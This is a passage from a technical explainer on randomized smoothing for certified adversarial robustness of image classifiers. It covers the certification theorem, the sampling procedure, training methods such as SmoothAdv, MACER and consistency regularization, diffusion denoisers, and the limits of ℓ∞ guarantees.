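Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

By the same argument, the share of any other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A is certain to win if the lower bound on its share is larger than this upper bound, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R.

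In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 90.8% of the vote, and one of length 1 with at least 62.8%. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a length of 1.16.

With two classes, R is σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same distance that the flat-boundary formula gives for an error rate of 1 − pA. That formula estimates the distance to the base classifier's boundary and holds only if the boundary is flat. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, however, so R is a lower limit on the distance to the vote's boundary, whatever the shape of the region where the base classifier errs.

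### How tight the guarantee is

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has exactly these shares at x but whose smoothed answer at x + δ is not A. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

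For some nonlinear f, the guarantee can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns −1 on an interval around zero and 1 everywhere else. If σ = 1 and the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61, about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall outside it, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 at zero, although f returns −1 there. Moving x in either direction increases that share, so no perturbation changes this output. The certified radius is only 0.1, however, because a classifier with a flat boundary 0.1 away would give the same 54% share, and the guarantee must hold for that classifier too.

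Certifying a larger radius requires more information about f. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for instance, also uses the gradient of the top class's probability.

### A limit on the slope

Salman and colleagues prove the same theorem from the slope of the smoothed probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that f(x + ξ) equals A. A base classifier's answer jumps at its decision boundary, but p has no jumps, just as heat flow turns a sharp edge in temperature into a gradual one. Its gradient is

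∇p(x) = average of [ ξ/σ² over the copies that f assigns to A, and 0 over the rest ].

This formula contains no derivative of f, so the gradient of p stays finite however steep or jagged the network is. For a given value of p, the gradient is largest when the noisy copies assigned to A all lie on one side of a flat boundary. In that case Φ⁻¹(p) changes by 1/σ per unit of distance, so 1/σ is the maximum rate for any f.

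Over a distance r, Φ⁻¹ of A's probability can fall by at most r/σ, and that of any other class can rise by at most r/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so it cannot close until 2r/σ equals its original size, which happens at the certified radius, r = R.

The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters because a nearly unanimous vote changes much more slowly than a close one. The slope of p itself is at most 0.40/σ when p is 0.5, but only 0.027/σ when p is 0.99. Using the limit of 0.40/σ everywhere would give a radius of 0.61 in the example instead of 1.16, and even a unanimous vote could never certify more than 1.25σ. (Salman and colleagues state this simpler limit as 0.80/σ, which is correct but twice as large as necessary.)

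The limit of 1/σ applies at every input, including ones unlike anything in the training set, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the training points. The limit comes from the Gaussian noise rather than from training. It applies to the averaged classifier and does not constrain the slope of the network inside it.

### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps:

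1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, set so that it is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

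The second step needs new samples because the class that came out ahead in the first step may have done so partly by chance, and counting the same samples again would overstate its probability. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class will normally get less than half the votes in the second step, and the procedure abstains.

Estimating pA by sampling reduces the radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on pA is 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. With 1,000 copies, the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

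The procedure sets pB to 1 − pA, as if all the remaining votes went to a single rival. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that the resulting radius never exceeds the full formula's. If the top class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives 0.13. If the top class has 40% and the runner-up 20%, the full formula still gives 0.15, but the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually went mostly to one class, so the simplification seldom reduces the radius much.

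Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the classifier assigns all n noisy copies to the same class and the allowed failure probability is α, the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.8σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

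In their CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.75 on 25% of the test images. At a radius of 1.0 the figure was zero, because the limit of 3.8σ is 0.95.

The 0.1% is the probability that the noise draws produce a false certificate for a given input, not the probability that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is valid, no perturbation within the radius changes g's answer, however much the attacker knows about the network or the noise level.

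A certificate is also useful when the input may already have been attacked. The user certifies the image as received. If the certified radius exceeds the length of the attacker's perturbation, the original image lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same answer.

Certification is slow. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the 50,000 ImageNet test images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Returning an answer without a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues classify as few as 100 noisy copies, which takes 0.15 seconds, and abstain if the top class's lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, they abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

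An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than the true robust radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's exact answer does not change, but a finite sample will often be too small to determine it, so the attacker can make the system abstain most of the time.

### Earlier guarantees

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind, and theirs was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet. They derived the guarantee from differential privacy, which adds noise to computations on a database so that the results reveal little about any one record. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise hides small changes to the pixels, an attacker who makes such changes cannot shift the distribution of the network's answers by much.

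Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius by measuring the difference between the two clouds of noisy copies with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures for comparing distributions. Both methods use a general bound on how much the answers can change, whereas Cohen and colleagues found the exact worst case. The table gives each formula's radius for two classes at σ = 0.5, assuming the vote shares are known exactly.

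| Share of the top class | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The first formula stays below 0.29 no matter how clear the vote is, because the privacy result it relies on holds only for a limited range of settings.

### Why noise training alone remains weak

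The guarantee is consistent with the attacks on noise-trained networks because it covers the vote over noisy copies, while those attacks target the network's direct answer. Suppose that a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5. It may also misclassify a point at distance 0.1 from the clean image. If the network answers directly, an attacker who finds that point succeeds. If the same network serves as the base classifier, it still classifies at least 98.3% of the noisy copies of that point correctly, so the vote returns the correct class.

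Answering from a single noisy copy is an intermediate case. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can then raise the error rate by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The total variation distance between the two noise clouds is the largest difference between the shares of them that any region can hold. For σ = ε = 0.5 it is 0.38, so a classifier that errs on 10% of noisy copies without an attack errs on at most 48% under attack. For an image with an error rate of 1%, the half-space argument gives a tighter limit of 9.2%. Voting over many noisy copies removes these errors, because the vote is right whenever the correct class gets the most votes.

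A certified answer is stable but may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that is confidently wrong about an input can receive a certificate that it will stay wrong throughout the surrounding region. A base classifier that labels every image a cat would get the largest possible radius on every image. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

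The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful radius. It holds even for an untrained network, but the radius is zero if that network's answers are evenly split over the noisy copies. The same can happen with a network that is accurate on clean images but has never seen noisy ones. Lecuyer and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require training with noise, but when they trained without it, certified accuracy was close to zero.

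## Is noise training enough for a smoothed classifier?

Noise training does little for a network that classifies an image directly, but it gives randomized smoothing a base classifier that can recognize noisy copies of the image. Without it, the right class seldom wins the vote over those copies by a large enough margin for a useful certificate. Plain noise training is not the best choice, though. Methods that train the base classifier specifically for the vote certify many more images at large radii, and the strongest recent results at small radii come from removing the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

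### Why the votes depend on noisy training

Certifying a radius r requires the right class to get at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the votes. For r = 0.5, the required share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. Stronger noise lowers this share but makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

An ordinary network, trained on clean photographs, seldom recognizes noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimensions clean and noisy photographs form two sets that hardly overlap, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on clean photographs to be accurate on noisy ones.

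*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier methods with and without noise training. The methods certify CIFAR-10 images in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, using Laplace or uniform noise instead of Gaussian. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10–13% without noise training and 56–70% with it. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% at any radius, so the networks trained without noise were probably doing little more than that.

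The training noise should also match the noise used in the vote at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues found that when they predicted with σ = 0.5, training at any other noise level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise lowered it more than too much.

### From the training loss to the vote

The share of votes is awkward to train on, because a single vote jumps from wrong to right and has no useful gradient. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace each vote with F, the probability that the network gives to the right class. Since the logarithm is a concave function,

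−ln [ average of F(x + ξ) ] ≤ average of −ln F(x + ξ).

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss under noise. Lowering it pushes down an upper limit on the loss of the averaged classifier.

Replacing votes with probabilities is only an approximation, but the same loss also limits the number of wrong votes directly. If the network misclassifies a noisy copy, F is at most ½ there, so the loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The share of wrong votes therefore satisfies

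1 − pA ≤ (average loss under noise) / ln 2.

An average loss of 0.01 means that at most 1.4% of the votes are wrong, which guarantees a radius of 1.09 at σ = 0.5. An average loss above 0.35 does not guarantee any radius.

The limit can be very loose. In the earlier example with an average loss of 1.38, the network was right on 90% of the copies, enough for a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. The loss is also a poor guide to large radii. Raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.55, but if the loss on each wrong vote is about 2, the average loss falls by only about 0.02. The network can also lower its loss by becoming more confident about copies it already classifies correctly, which adds no correct votes.

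### Certified accuracy with plain noise training

Cohen and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier for each noise level. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the ℓ2 radius at the top of each column.

| σ | Clean images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
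| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the results were:

| σ | Clean images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

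The zeros arise because sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, so weak noise rules out large radii. Strong noise, however, hides the details that distinguish the classes. On CIFAR-10, going from σ = 0.12 to σ = 1 lowers clean accuracy by 36 points and raises the share of images certified at a radius of 1.5 from zero to 14%.

### Attacking the vote during training

Salman and colleagues kept the certification procedure and changed only the training. For each image, their method, SmoothAdv, does the following:

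1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Use PGD or a similar search to find the perturbation within a chosen ℓ2 distance that most raises the loss of the averaged classifier, estimated from those noise vectors.
3. Add the same noise vectors to the perturbed image and train on the resulting copies.

The attack targets the vote, so the network trains on images where the vote is weakest. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certified radii because it protects the network's direct prediction rather than the vote.

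With the best model for each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, from 22% to 38% at 1.0 and from 7% to 18% at 2.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5. Pre-training on ImageNet added another 4 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0.

An attack on the noise-trained classifiers suggests that they were less robust than the models of Salman and colleagues, not just harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy that Salman and colleagues could guarantee for their own models was higher than the accuracy that the noise-trained models kept under attack.

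### Training for a large radius

*MACER* leaves out the attack and puts the certified radius into the loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, minimize

−ln [ average of F(x + ξ) ] + λ max(0, target − radius),

where the second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. They compute the radius from average probabilities instead of votes, so that it has a gradient. Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1, which would make training unstable, but the penalty stops once the radius reaches the target and so avoids the steepest part.

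Estimating the first term, the loss of the averaged classifier, requires several noisy copies of each image. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 16. Training on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 took 118 hours, longer than the 54 hours for plain noise training but shorter than the 193 hours for SmoothAdv.

### Making the noisy copies agree

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) proposes a simpler method, which adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. If all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. The penalty is the cross-entropy between each copy's predicted probabilities and the mean over the copies, and it also discourages a mean that is undecided between classes. Two copies per image are enough.

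For squared error, plain noise training already acts as a regularizer by penalizing the variance of the output, but it gives that variance too little weight for a large certified radius. Penalizing disagreement increases the weight.

Jeong and Shin compared the methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the average certified radius, where misclassified images count as zero.

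| Training | Clean images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed settings | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.689 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |

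Plain noise training gives the lowest certified accuracy at every radius above zero. Adding the consistency penalty with λ = 10 lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and nearly triples certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5. Most of the deficit therefore comes from the training method rather than from an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Training took 4.6 hours with noise only, 8.7 with the consistency penalty, 14.1 with MACER and 23.1 with tuned SmoothAdv.

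The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness returns when training favors robustness more strongly. Tuned SmoothAdv certifies the most images at radius 1.5 but loses 12 points of clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, a very strong consistency penalty could produce a classifier that has the largest possible radius on every image but is no more accurate than chance.

Zhai and colleagues reported a larger average radius for MACER than for SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin found the opposite order in their own tests. Their MACER figures differed slightly from those of Zhai and colleagues, which they traced to MACER's official code, which by default tested on only 500 CIFAR-10 images.

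The stability training of Li and colleagues, which trains the network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its noisy copies, had an average radius of 0.521, about the same as plain noise training. Jeong and Shin attribute the lack of improvement to the added requirement that the network perform well on clean inputs, which the vote never uses.

The gains on ImageNet are smaller. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 37% with noise only, 41% with the consistency penalty, and 43% with either SmoothAdv or MACER. These figures come from 500 test images, so each is uncertain by about 2 points.

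### A denoiser before an ordinary classifier

The base classifier can also consist of two networks, one that removes the noise and one that classifies the result. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the pair as a single function. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Diffusion models are image generators that learn to recover images from copies with many levels of Gaussian noise, so one model can be used for every σ.

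A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues ran it for a single step at the matching noise level and passed its estimate of the clean image to the classifier. This was faster and gave higher accuracy, probably because each further step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original image.

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The middle row shows the best result at each radius from earlier methods that trained the base classifier for smoothing.

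| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training only | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Best earlier training for smoothing | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The denoiser does much better at small radii but much worse at 3.0. Part of the gap at 3.0 may come from using fewer samples. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which allows only 3 wrong votes when certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1. The 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used allow about 100.

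On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser reached 63.0%, and 65.5% after the classifier was trained further on denoised images. SmoothAdv with extra data reached 63.4%. At a radius of 1.0, SmoothAdv did better, reaching 39.6% compared with 35.5% for the denoiser with the further-trained classifier.

The classifier in this method needs no noise training, but the diffusion model was trained extensively on noisy images, to remove the noise rather than to classify. Some of the gain over the earlier noise-trained classifier probably comes from scale and additional data. On ImageNet, the method combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, while the earlier classifier was a much smaller ResNet-50.

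### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

If a denoiser misjudges the noise, its output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images were further from the originals at larger σ. This may help explain why the denoiser falls behind at large radii.

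Hedayatnia and colleagues address this by training the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful mistakes. Starting from random noise, a search similar to PGD adjusts the noise to maximize the classifier's loss on the denoised image. The classifier then trains on that image. They report new records for certified accuracy and average certified radius on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The training searches for the worst noise, although the certificate depends only on the classifier's performance on random noise.

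Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, instead addressed the need to choose one σ for all images. They found that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies considerably from image to image. Their system uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second, with that σ, to choose the class. The first classifier certifies a radius within which the choice of σ cannot change, and the final answer is certified within the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

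On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, this system had a certified accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the image. A diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 52.4% at that radius but certified no images at 2.0, where the adaptive system reached 17.0% and a denoiser with σ fixed at 1 reached 24.0%. Choosing σ for each image therefore lets one system cover a wider range of radii, but a fixed σ suited to the radius certifies more images. The adaptive system's classifier had also received extra training, so the comparison, if anything, favors that system.

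Both of these approaches use diffusion denoisers and further training of the classifier. Plain noise training now serves mainly as a baseline.

### The cost of estimating an average

Better base classifiers have made the sampling behind each certificate slower. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies per second on a modern graphics processor. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying one image takes about two minutes, and the 10,000 test images take two weeks.

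Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and then calibrates the predicted radii once on held-out data. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee for most inputs from the same source as the held-out data. An attacked input doesn't come from that source, so the guarantee is weaker than a certificate from fresh samples of the input itself.

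Abstention is a smaller problem on ordinary data. When Cohen and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, the smoothed classifier abstained mostly on images it would have got wrong anyway. Its accuracy was 65%, compared with 69% with 10,000 copies.

### Guarantees for ℓ∞ perturbations

A certificate of ℓ2 radius r also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to r/√d, because changing all d coordinates by that amount gives a vector of length r. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images at that limit. The usual limit for attacks, 8/255, requires a radius of 1.74, and their best certified accuracy at 1.75 was 25%. For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2, four times the largest in the table above.

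Noise of a different shape cannot remove this difficulty. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier against ℓp perturbations of size ε, for p above 2. They proved that in 99% of the pixels the noise variance must be at least of order

d^(1−2/p) ε² (1 − g)/g²,

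where g is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. For ℓ∞ perturbations the power of d is 1, so the standard deviation must grow in proportion to ε√d. The noise needed to match an ℓ∞ adversary in a linear model with equal weights grew in the same way. As d increases, Blum and colleagues conclude, the noise will eventually drown the useful content of the image.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that certificates from noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels depend on d in much the same way as those from Gaussian noise. Later work credits that paper and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) with first noting the problem.

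Higher resolution need not weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee, though, if the extra pixels only repeat information. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that first averages each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the high-resolution image can carry twice the noise and the classifier gives the same answers with twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

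Most attempts to get around the limit have focused on ℓ2 guarantees. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in a lower-dimensional space and proves a tight ℓ2 radius for the original input. It also describes a 2023 method that projects the input before smoothing, which guarantees a larger volume of safe perturbations. A larger volume need not mean a larger radius in every direction. An ℓ2 radius for the full image also still has to be divided by √d to cover ℓ∞ attacks.
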